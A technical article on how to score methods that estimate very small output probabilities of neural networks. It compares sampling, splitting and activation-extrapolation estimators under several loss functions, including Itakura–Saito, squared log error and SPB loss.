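# How to judge estimators of very small neural network output probabilities

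## Probabilities too small to sample, and what it takes to score an estimate

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a neural network produces a particular kind of output when that output is too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size. Most of its tools come from rare-event simulation, a branch of statistics long used to study queueing, insurance and communication networks, and have only recently been applied to language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out the problem for these models and presents a benchmark built at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic failures of AI.

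Very small probabilities matter in practice because a heavily used model handles so many inputs that rare outputs can still occur. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, call low-probability events at that scale "eventual certainties". Inputs can also shift because of an attack or a change of setting, and a failure that was rare on the old inputs may be common on the new ones.

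### The probability in question

The givens are a model M, a probability distribution D over inputs, and a property C that is either true (1) or false (0) of any output. The unknown is the probability that the property holds when the input x is a random draw from D:

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

Both D and C need exact definitions, but even a loosely worded property like "the model writes buggy code" can be given one. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a companion post to the paper, does this by giving the output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in "yes".

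The running example is a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. This one always outputs the token with the highest logit, so the same input always produces the same output and only the input is random. Suppose the target token is "tree" and the model outputs it on one in a million random inputs. Then C is "the output is 'tree'" and p = 10⁻⁶. A model that chooses its output partly at random fits the same definition, because its random bits can count as part of the input.

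The probability p depends on both the model and the input distribution D. During Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), a listener asked why the chance of catastrophe under an ordinary distribution should tell anyone much about an adversarial one. Hilton answered that the tester picks D with the danger in mind, though he did not think this answer fully satisfactory. If nobody can write a fake newspaper convincing enough to trigger the bad behaviour, the tester can randomise the details they are unsure of and hope that the resulting distribution includes a convincing version. The task is then to estimate the trigger's small probability under D.

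### Naive sampling

The obvious method is to draw n inputs from D, run the model on each and report the fraction that give "tree". Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, and a variable of that kind has variance p(1−p). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). What matters is how large this is compared with p itself, and dividing by p gives the relative error:

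relative error = √((1−p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The product np is the expected number of hits, so precision depends almost entirely on the number of hits. About a hundred hits give a relative error of 10%, whatever p is, and the number of runs needed to get them grows as 1/p. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) derive the same formula in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* and call the amount of computation prohibitive at probabilities such as 10⁻⁹. The table applies the formula to 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs, the number that Wu and Hilton allowed.

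| p | Expected hits in 65,536 runs | Chance of no hit at all | Relative error | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 66 | practically 0 | 12% | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 52% | 120% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 | 94% | 390% | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 99.993% | 12,000% | 10¹¹ |

In the running example, naive sampling with 65,536 runs cannot return an estimate close to the true probability of one in a million. It returns zero 94% of the time, and otherwise it returns at least 1/65,536, which is about fifteen times too high.

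Naive sampling is still unbiased. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of an estimator's answers over many repetitions, while variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. In naive sampling, occasional large overestimates exactly balance the frequent zeros, but that doesn't help someone who runs the procedure only once. The distinction between bias and variance matters when judging alternatives to naive sampling, because extra compute reduces variance but not a bias that comes from a wrong assumption. Relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by p, does not measure bias.

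### Importance sampling, splitting and activation extrapolation

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event common, and corrects for the switch by weighting each hit by its old probability divided by its new one. Suppose the model outputs "tree" only when the last input token is a certain rare word, and even then only 1% of the time. Under D, this word comes last in one of every 10,000 inputs. Always putting it last makes "tree" appear on 1% of runs. Each hit then has a weight of 1/10,000, and 65,536 runs yield about 655 hits and a relative error of 4%.

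The difficulty is finding the word. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the new distribution leaves every triggering input possible, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) stress in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that its variance depends heavily on the choice of distribution. If a second, unrelated group of inputs also produces "tree" and the new distribution hardly ever reaches it, a typical experiment misses that group's share of p and gives an estimate that is too low.

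Wu and Hilton introduced two importance sampling methods. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each input position separately and raises the probability of tokens that, on average, increase the target's score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high target score, so it can exploit tokens that matter only in combination. Importance sampling also works on large models, with the randomness in the model's replies instead of its inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fix the query and estimate how often the replies are harmful. They sample replies from an unsafe version of the model, reweight them, and estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 replies sampled from the original model would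 include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

Splitting writes the rare event as a chain of less rare ones. In the example, one can measure how far the score of "tree" falls below the winning score and set thresholds so that about a tenth of inputs pass the first, a tenth of those pass the next, and so on. Six such stages give a probability of 10⁻⁶, and each one-in-ten chance is easy to estimate. At each stage the procedure discards the inputs below the threshold, copies the survivors and perturbs the copies, rejecting any change that would take them back below it. Bréhier and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with perfect sampling at every stage, is unbiased. The computation it needs grows with the square of the logarithm of p. At p = 10⁻⁹, leaving aside sorting, that is a factor of roughly 450, compared with a billion for naive sampling. Practical versions sample each stage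 only approximately and can be much less efficient.

Small perturbations suit continuous quantities better than text. Parulekar and Liu's Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) therefore applies splitting to the model's activations, the internal values it computes on the way to an output, and samples them from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs. This introduces a new source of bias, because the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail and some of the extreme activations the sampler reaches may not correspond to any actual string of tokens.

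Activation extrapolation doesn't search for triggering inputs. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to the activations or scores, and estimates the rare probability from the distribution's tail. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which Wu and Hilton intended as a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the difference between the target's score and the top score.

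QLD is biased because it assumes that its two parts are independent. The method chooses them to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, particularly at extreme values. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than usual, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind the importance sampling methods, as expected if the variance was gone and the bias remained.

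ARC is enthusiastic about this family, despite its second place, because of cases where search is hopeless. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a less extreme example. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Naive sampling needs about 10¹⁸ runs to see the failure once, while someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in all. That gives only about one hit per condition, so the estimate would be rough, but even 300 million runs would be far fewer than 10¹⁸. Whether methods can find such structure in a trained network is a separate question, and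 QLD, which looks only at the last layer, is a modest start.

### The estimator that always answers zero

An estimator that never runs the model and always answers zero has a squared error of p², which is 10⁻¹² on the running example. Naive sampling with 65,536 runs has a mean squared error of p(1−p)/n, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is fifteen times larger. Always answering zero gives the lower error whenever the expected number of hits is below one, and the gap widens as the event gets rarer. At p = 10⁻⁹, the error of naive sampling is about 15,000 times larger.

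Absolute error also fails to separate serious estimates from useless ones. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which most people would be glad to have, has the same absolute error as an estimate of zero. Averaging squared error over many targets makes the problem worse. A 10% miss on a target with p = 10⁻⁵ adds as much squared error as answering zero on a target with p = 10⁻⁶, and a million times as much as answering zero on one with p = 10⁻⁹. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the most probable targets.

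Specialists in rare-event simulation therefore measure error relative to p. Bai and colleagues start by requiring that an estimate lie, with high probability, within some fraction δ of the truth, where δ is less than one. An estimate of zero is off by the whole of p, so it fails for every δ. But averaging the squares of relative errors can still favor an estimator that always returns zero. Its squared relative error is 1 at any p, while naive sampling in the running example averages about 15. Overestimates can be many times too large, whereas an underestimate can never miss by more than 100%. An auditor needs a score that penalizes underestimates more heavily, since an estimate of zero implies that the failure will not happen.

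### Four choices behind every test

Comparing estimators requires choosing a reference, a set of targets, a budget and a loss, and each choice can change the result.

The reference is the value used in place of the true p. Wu and Hilton used transformers of one, two and four layers, which were small enough for them to measure the hit rate over 2³² random inputs and use it as the reference. This took about 65,000 times the budget they gave each estimator. Hilton defends that much computation on the grounds that it is feasible to do once with a toy model.

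The targets were up to 256 randomly chosen output tokens for each model and input distribution, all with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Parulekar and Liu found that ITGIS and MHIS estimates often collapse to zero on the rarest tokens, so a benchmark with more of those tokens would make both methods look worse.

The budget has to be small enough for naive sampling to fail, or other methods have nothing to improve on. Wu and Hilton chose 2¹⁶ model calls partly because the square of that number exceeds 10⁹, so QLD could in principle detect even their rarest targets. They also reasoned that naive sampling would almost never find the target, so they used the best constant guess in its place. This is fair for most of the range but less so at the very top, where p = 10⁻⁵. There, naive sampling finds the target nearly half the time, and a single hit gives an estimate only about 50%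 too high.

The loss combines the errors on all the targets into one number, and the choice of loss can change which estimator scores better, even when the estimates stay the same. Parulekar and Liu scored GA-AMLS and QLD on the same benchmark under several losses. GA-AMLS did better at all three model sizes under squared error on a logarithmic scale, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. QLD did better under losses that penalise underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

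## Loss functions for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude

GA-AMLS and QLD can swap places without any change in their estimates because different losses put different prices on the same error. Three losses account for most published scores. Squared error is (p − q)². Squared log error is (ln p − ln q)², so only the ratio of the two numbers matters. Itakura–Saito loss also depends only on that ratio:

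p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The Itakura–Saito loss is zero when the estimate equals the true probability and positive otherwise. Wu and Hilton used it as their main score and credit it to a 1968 conference paper on telephony by Itakura and Saito. The table shows the value of each loss for a target with p = 10⁻⁶.

| Estimate | Squared error | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 9.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 21.2 | 94.4 |
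| 10 times too low | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 times too low | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 2 times too high | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 10 times too high | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 times too high | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 21.2 | 3.6 |

For a target with p = 10⁻⁹, the last two columns would stay the same and the squared errors would all be a million times smaller.

Both ratio-based losses can be written in terms of x = ln(p/q), which is positive when the estimate is too low. Squared log error is x², and Itakura–Saito loss is eˣ − x − 1. For small errors, Itakura–Saito loss is close to x²/2, or half the squared log error. For large errors, it grows roughly in proportion to p/q when the estimate is too low, but only with the logarithm of q/p when the estimate is too high. An estimate ten times too low has the same Itakura–Saito loss as one about 2,200 times too high.

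This makes the average sensitive to a few bad underestimates. If a method's estimate for one target is a thousand times too low, the loss on that target is 992. With 256 targets, that adds 3.9 to the average, which is more than the score of a sensible constant guess.

Economists use the same loss, called QLIKE, to score forecasts of how much a share price will fluctuate. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) reports it alongside squared error and notes that it penalises forecasts more heavily when they are too low. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) considers this a defect, because the ranking can wrongly favour forecasts that are biased upwards. Someone auditing a model for a dangerous failure can more easily accept an upward bias.

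### What a proper loss rewards

Wu and Hilton treat squared log error as a secondary check because it isn't a proper scoring rule, although it penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally.

The idea of a proper loss comes from forecasting yes-or-no events. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, call a loss proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p can do no better, on average, than to report p. The loss is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the theory from a 1956 result by McCarthy, through work in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s, to a complete characterisation by Gneiting and Raftery in 2007. Parulekar and Liu take their requirement that a loss be proper from Gneiting and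 Raftery.

A benchmark scores estimates against a probability instead of a single event, so the forecaster's uncertainty is about p itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks p is either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, with even odds. Under Itakura–Saito loss, the expected loss of reporting q is

E[p]/q + ln q − E[ln p] − 1

where E stands for the average over the forecaster's beliefs. The last two terms don't depend on q. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives q = E[p], the ordinary mean, which here is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under squared log error, the best report is the one whose logarithm equals the average of ln p. That is the geometric mean, 10⁻⁷.

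| Report | Expected Itakura–Saito loss | Expected squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 | 36.5 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 49.0 | 21.2 |

Although Itakura–Saito loss is asymmetric, it gives the forecaster no reason to overestimate, because expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the mean.

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, someone assessing safety wants the mean. The forecaster in the example thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. Over a million uses, the first would produce about ten failures and the second almost none, so the mean gives an expected total of about five. The geometric mean gives 0.1, and a user relying on it would overlook the even chance of about ten failures.

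The case for the mean is weaker if what matters is whether any failure occurs. The chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 50%, because a failure is nearly certain in the pessimistic case and very unlikely in the optimistic one. Treating the mean as the true probability gives 99% and treating the geometric mean as the true probability gives 10%, so neither can replace the full spread of beliefs here. The mean is accurate again when failures are unlikely overall. For 10,000 uses, the correct chance is 4.8%, while the mean gives 4.9% and the geometric mean gives 0.1%.

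The mean also gives a lot of weight to large values of p that the forecaster thinks are unlikely. A forecaster who is 99% sure that p is 10⁻⁹, but allows a 1% chance that it is 10⁻⁵, should report about 10⁻⁷ under Itakura–Saito loss, which is a hundred times the value they think likely. That seems right when p is the probability of a catastrophic failure. A researcher who only wants to know which method usually gets the order of magnitude right may reasonably prefer squared log error.

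A proper loss can penalise a noisy estimator even if it is unbiased. Suppose an estimator returns 0.1p on half its runs and 1.9p on the other half. Its average is p, so it is unbiased, but its average Itakura–Saito loss is 3.4. Multiplying every answer by 5.3 makes the estimator biased but cuts the loss to 0.8. This happens because someone who sees only the answer q, and has no other information about the scale of p, should think that p is equally likely to be 10q or 0.53q. The mean of those is 5.3q, which is the answer that minimises the expected loss. The same can happen to other noisy, unbiased methods, including importance sampling, unless someone corrects their answers first.

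### A family of proper losses

Buja and colleagues show that every smooth proper loss comes from a weight function ω(t), which is never negative. The loss for estimating q when the truth is p, over and above the loss of a correct report, is

∫ from p to q of (t − p) ω(t) dt

To interpret this loss, suppose many users will each withdraw a model if its failure probability exceeds a personal threshold t. An estimate leads a user to the wrong decision only if t lies between p and q, and the penalty for that mistake is the distance between t and p. The loss sums these penalties, weighting each threshold by ω(t).

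Parulekar and Liu build their shifted-power Bregman (SPB) loss on the weight ω(t) = t^(−α), with a small shift that keeps the loss finite at an estimate of zero. Larger values of α put more weight on thresholds close to zero. Without the shift, two members of the family are familiar:

- With α = 0, the integral of (t − p) is (q − p)²/2, which is half the squared error.
- With α = 2, the integral of 1/t − p/t² is ln(q/p) + p/q − 1, which is Itakura–Saito loss.

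To see how the loss depends on the rarity of the target, substitute t = pu. The integral becomes

p^(2−α) × ∫ from 1 to q/p of (u − 1) u^(−α) du

The integral now depends only on the ratio q/p, and all the dependence on scale is in the factor in front. Multiplying the loss by p^(α−2) cancels that factor, so a tenfold error gives the same loss at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. For Itakura–Saito loss (α = 2), the factor is already 1, so this weight is unnecessary.

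With the scale weight in place, the loss for an estimate m times too high is the integral of (u − 1)u^(−α) from 1 to m. For an estimate m times too low, replacing u by 1/u gives the integral of (u − 1)u^(α−3) over the same range. The two losses are equal for every m when −α = α − 3, which means α = 1.5. Underestimates have the larger loss when α is above 1.5, and overestimates do when it is below. At α = 1.5, the loss in either direction is 2√m + 2/√m − 4.

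The next table gives the losses with the scale weight. Its last column shows the report with the lowest expected loss for the earlier forecaster, who considers 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ equally likely.

| α | Related loss | 10 times too low | 10 times too high | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half the squared relative error | 0.4 | 40.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | Log loss | 1.4 | 6.7 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1.5 | Boosting loss | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
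| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | None in common use | 40.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Log loss, the usual loss for fitting a classifier, has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is almost exactly 1/t for rare events. With the scale weight added, log loss penalizes overestimates more heavily than underestimates, which makes it the mirror image of Itakura–Saito loss. Buja and colleagues derived boosting loss from boosting, a technique for combining many weak classifiers. The weight of boosting loss is close to t^(−1.5) for small probabilities, so it has the same shape as the symmetric member of the family.

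The last column shows a problem with the scale weight. Every loss in the family is proper without it, and the best report is always the mean, 5 × 10⁻⁶. Adding the weight makes every loss improper except the one with α = 2, because the weight depends on p, which the forecaster doesn't know. The best report becomes E[p^(α−1)]/E[p^(α−2)], which equals E[p] for all beliefs only when α = 2. At α = 1.5, the torn forecaster should report 10⁻⁷, the same as under squared log error.

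Parulekar and Liu argue that the weights do no harm, because they are fixed in advance and the total loss is still lowest when every estimate equals its true probability. But the same is true of squared log error, which they reject as improper. Propriety depends on which estimate minimizes the expected loss when the true probability is uncertain, and in that case the weighted symmetric loss behaves like squared log error. The weighted loss is still a reasonable measure of accuracy in orders of magnitude, but anyone designing a benchmark with a symmetric loss has to choose between propriety and equal treatment of common and rare targets. Without the weights, the loss at α = 1.5 is proper, but the same relative error counts a hundred times as much at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹.

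### Scoring against a noisy reference

So far we have treated p as the exact probability, but in practice the reference value is estimated from samples and is therefore noisy. Over 2³² sampled inputs, a target with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs about 4.3 times on average, and Parulekar and Liu put the relative error of its reference value at about 48%.

Forecasters of market volatility have the same difficulty, because nobody can observe the true variance of a day's return, even afterwards. They score forecasts against a stand-in such as the squared return, which is right on average but very noisy. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007) examined nine common losses and found that only squared error and QLIKE still rank forecasts as they would with the true variance. With normally distributed returns, the optimal forecasts under the nine losses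 ranged from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it.

The reason is easy to see for Itakura–Saito loss. Call the noisy reference r, and suppose two estimators answer a and b. The difference between their losses is

r(1/a − 1/b) + ln(a/b)

The reference r appears only as a multiplier, so averaging over its noise replaces r with its mean, p. The average difference is therefore the same as if p were known. This holds for every unweighted loss in the power family, provided the estimates don't depend on the noise in the reference. The noise raises both estimators' average losses by the same amount.

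Squared log error compares the log of an estimate with ln r, where r is a noisy reference value for the true probability p, and the average of ln r is lower than ln p. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.5p or 1.5p, which is about as noisy as a real reference at 10⁻⁹. An estimator that answers 0.87p then has a lower expected error than one that answers exactly p.

| Loss | Estimator that answers p | Estimator that answers 0.87p |
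|---|---|---|
| Squared log error | 0.322 | 0.302 |
| Itakura–Saito | 0.144 | 0.154 |

Squared log error prefers the wrong answer. Itakura–Saito loss prefers the right one, and by 0.010, the same margin as with a perfect reference.

Patton also proved that QLIKE is the only loss that passes his test and depends on the ratio alone, and that the power family above consists of the passing losses whose rankings don't change with the units of measurement. His proofs assume a stand-in that varies continuously, and he left discrete stand-ins, such as counts of hits, for later work. This gap matters little here because the averaging argument works for counts too, leaving open only whether other losses would also pass.

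Losses that pass the test can still disagree with one another. When Patton compared two simple forecasts of the volatility of IBM shares, one had a significantly lower QLIKE loss, while the other had a lower squared error, though not significantly. *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) shows that two such losses can produce completely contradictory rankings. Each loss ranks imperfect estimates as it would with a perfect reference, but one still has to choose which loss to use.

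The guarantee also fails if the benchmark uses the noisy reference for anything besides scoring, such as selecting the targets. Wu and Hilton kept only tokens with a reference of at least 10⁻⁹, which means at least five hits in 2³² inputs. A token with a true probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ gets that many only 43% of the time, and when it does, its reference averages 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The selected references near the lower limit are therefore too high on average, which favours estimators that overestimate. Raising the minimum to 20 hits reduces this bias, but a token that gets 20 hits on average still has a reference about 17% too high when it qualifies.

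Weighting has a similar effect. Parulekar and Liu compute the scale weight from the reference, so for any α other than 2 the reference is no longer a simple multiplier. In the example above, the weighted loss at α = 1.5 is also lower for the estimator that returns 0.87p.

These distortions are small compared with the errors of current methods. At 4.3 expected hits, excluding samples with no hits, the noise lowers the best estimate under squared log error by about 10%, while current methods are often wrong by a factor of ten or more. The distortions matter most when methods perform similarly. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest hits, some of the closer comparisons between GA-AMLS and QLD changed.

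### The score of the best constant

An estimator's score should be compared with a baseline, and the natural baseline is the best single number to give for every target. For example, if the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, their natural logarithms span a range of ln(10⁴) = 9.21.

Under squared log error, the best constant is the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, 10⁻⁷. Its score is the variance of a uniform distribution of that width, 9.21²/12 = 7.1. Under Itakura–Saito loss, the best constant is the mean of the targets, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and its score is the logarithm of the mean minus the mean of the logarithms:

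ln(1.1 × 10⁻⁶) − ln(10⁻⁷) ≈ 2.4

Wu and Hilton's measured baselines are close to this. Averaged over their eight input distributions, the best constant scores 2.49, 2.59 and 2.62 under Itakura–Saito loss for the one-, two- and four-layer models, and 6.47, 6.87 and 6.98 under squared log error. These numbers therefore reflect little more than the range of probabilities they drew their targets from.

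| Range of targets | Best constant, Itakura–Saito | Best constant, squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 | 21.6 |

A method with an Itakura–Saito loss of 1.5 would be clearly useful on the middle range and worse than a constant on the narrow one. The constant's score also varies within a single benchmark. On Wu and Hilton's one-layer model with random English words as input, the constant scores 1.91, while on the two-layer model with Python tokens ending in a colon it scores 2.99. A loss of 2.0 would be worse than the constant in the first case and clearly better in the second, so a raw score means little without the constant's score on the same targets.

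Squared log error converts easily into a typical error factor. The best constant estimate scores 7.07, and the square root of that is 2.66, so the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of e^2.66, or about 14. Itakura–Saito loss doesn't convert into a single factor, because a loss of 2.4 can come from an estimate five times too low or nearly thirty times too high.

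## Estimates of zero, and the unequal costs of guessing too low or too high

So far we have assumed that every estimate is above zero. Itakura–Saito loss contains p/q and squared log error contains ln q, so both are infinite when q is zero, and a single zero estimate makes a method's average loss infinite. A method that is exactly right on 255 targets and estimates zero for one more therefore scores the same as one that always estimates zero.

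Zeros are common because sampling methods build their estimates from hits. Importance sampling changes how much each hit counts, but a run with no hits still gives an estimate of zero. Unbiased estimators can also return zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the promising ones, drop some of the others and adjust the weights to match. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however they group the replies, but it is still zero if every reply misses the event.

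*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested a rival method that explores whole replies with a Markov chain. That method got no hits on events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Activation methods are less likely to give estimates of zero. QLD has billions of synthetic samples that could contain a hit, and GA-AMLS multiplies fractions that are all above zero, although the product can still be thousands of times too low.

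### Fitting the estimates to known answers

Before scoring, Wu and Hilton replace each estimate q with a·q^c + b. They choose the constants a, b and c to minimise Itakura–Saito loss, separately for each method and input distribution. To limit overfitting, they use leave-one-out validation, scoring each target with constants fitted on all the others.

The constant a corrects a method that is wrong by a fixed factor, and c stretches or compresses the estimates on a logarithmic scale. The constant b acts as a floor and replaces every zero, which is why the paper's plots of adjusted estimates contain horizontal lines of points. Suppose targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and a method is exactly right for those above 10⁻⁷ but returns zero for the rest. Its loss before adjustment is infinite. With b near 2 × 10⁻⁸, roughly the mean of the targets it missed, the loss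 is about 0.4, compared with 2.4 for the best constant. The fit would also turn naive sampling's many zeros into a single number, so ARC uses the best constant in place of naive sampling.

Parulekar and Liu object that the fit uses true probabilities, which a real user doesn't have. The objection is strongest for b. A floor of 2 × 10⁻⁸ works in the example because every target is at least 10⁻⁹, but an auditor who gets an estimate of zero for a real failure has no such guarantee. The true p could be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻³⁰. The auditor could fit the constants on more common outputs, whose probabilities can be measured by naive sampling. Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS in a similar way, on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. But they also found that QLD overestimates more as targets get rarer, so a correction fitted to common outputs may not work for rare ones.

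The fit is easier to defend as a test of how informative a method is, leaving aside whether its answers are on the right scale. For Itakura–Saito loss the two things separate exactly if the only adjustment is a single factor a and no estimate is zero. Write r = p/q for each target and R for the average of r. Then

average loss = (ln R − average of ln r) + (R − ln R − 1)

The best factor is a = R. Multiplying every estimate by it removes the second bracket and leaves the first unchanged.

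For a method that is always ten times too high, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 1.4. A user who learns about this bias can correct it by dividing by ten. For a method that is ten times too high on half the targets and ten times too low on the other half, the brackets are 1.6 and 2.4. No single correction factor reduces the 1.6, because nobody knows which answers are too high. Researchers deciding which kind of method to develop should care mostly about the first bracket, while someone relying on a raw estimate is affected by both. A benchmark could easily report both numbers.

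### Floors that need no true probabilities

A zero from naive sampling still gives an upper bound on the true probability p. The chance of no hits in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 65,536 runs without a hit, the bound is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

A pseudo-count replaces the zero with a positive estimate by adding a small number s, commonly 1 or ½, to the count of hits. A run with no hits in n samples then gives an estimate of about s/n. The table shows scores for these estimates on target probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, assuming that every run ends without a hit.

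| Floor after 65,536 runs without a hit | Estimate | Average Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| One extra hit | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 |
| Half an extra hit | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 |
| 0.056 of an extra hit | 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 |

The first three floors score worse than the best constant. The upper bound is not meant to be a best guess, and the usual pseudo-counts suit much more common events. The last row uses the mean of p after no hits, given a prior that puts p between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and treats every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. Extending the range down to 10⁻¹² would give a pseudo-count of 0.03. Choosing a good floor therefore requires a belief about how small p might be, but no measured probabilities.

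The rule of three also requires independent inputs from the original distribution D. Under importance sampling, a run without hits only bounds the event's probability under the new distribution. If no input has a weight above w, then p is at most 3w/n, but inputs that the new distribution rarely produces can have very large weights. An auditor could keep every weight at 2 or below by drawing half the inputs from D. The bound would then be 6/n, twice as high as if all the inputs had come from D.

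### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu change the loss instead of the estimates. Their SPB loss replaces the weight t^(−α), which is infinite at t = 0, with (t + ε)^(−α), where ε is a small positive number.

The shift slightly disturbs the rule that equal relative errors cost the same at every p. To keep the disturbance below a fraction η, for errors up to a factor m_max and true probabilities down to p_min, they prove that it is enough to have

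ε ≤ (p_min / m_max) × ((1 − η)^(−1/α) − 1)

With p_min = 10⁻⁹, errors up to tenfold, η = 5% and α = 1.5, the limit on ε is 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which is the value they use. The penalty for an estimate of zero is then about 2√(p/ε) − 4. At α = 2, they use ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, and the penalty is about p/ε.

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, when p = 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 3,000 |
| Zero, when p = 10⁻⁷ | 330 | 300,000 |
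| Zero, when p = 10⁻⁵ | 3,400 | 30,000,000 |
| Ten times too low, at any of these p | 3.0 | 6.7 |

An average of such losses can depend mostly on how many of the estimates are zero. Suppose all targets have p = 10⁻⁷, and a method returns zero on a tenth of them and is wrong by a factor of ten on the rest. At α = 1.5 its average loss is 36, and making all the other estimates perfect would only lower it to 33. Parulekar and Liu's measured averages for MHIS on the one-layer model are 456 at α = 1.5 and 312,000 at α = 2, far more than tenfold errors could produce.

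Occasional near-zero estimates have the same effect on better methods, because an estimate far below ε is penalized almost as heavily as a zero. At α = 2, QLD scores 5 or less on four of the eight input distributions for the two-layer model, but its average over all eight is 2,017. About 90% of that average comes from inputs made of hexadecimal characters. With 256 targets, one near-zero estimate for a target with p around 10⁻⁶ would be enough to make the hexadecimal score that high.

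The bound on ε is only an upper limit, so it doesn't settle how heavily zeros should be penalized. Any smaller ε also satisfies the bound and increases the penalty. At α = 2 the formula would allow an ε of 2.6 × 10⁻¹², but Parulekar and Liu add a second condition, that underestimates must be penalized more than overestimates even when the errors are small. Although this condition has little to do with zeros, it makes ε about eight times smaller and the penalty for zeros about eight times larger.

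A larger ε also weakens the penalty for nonzero underestimates of very small probabilities. At α = 2, setting ε = 10⁻¹⁰ would make a zero at p = 10⁻⁷ about as bad as a thousandfold underestimate, which seems reasonable, but it would also cut the loss for a tenfold underestimate at p = 10⁻⁹ from 6.7 to 2.8. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, their main comparisons between GA-AMLS and QLD held over nearly the whole range, while the scores of MHIS and ITGIS fell steeply as ε grew. SPB loss is therefore more reliable for comparing methods that rarely collapse than for measuring how much worse the others are.

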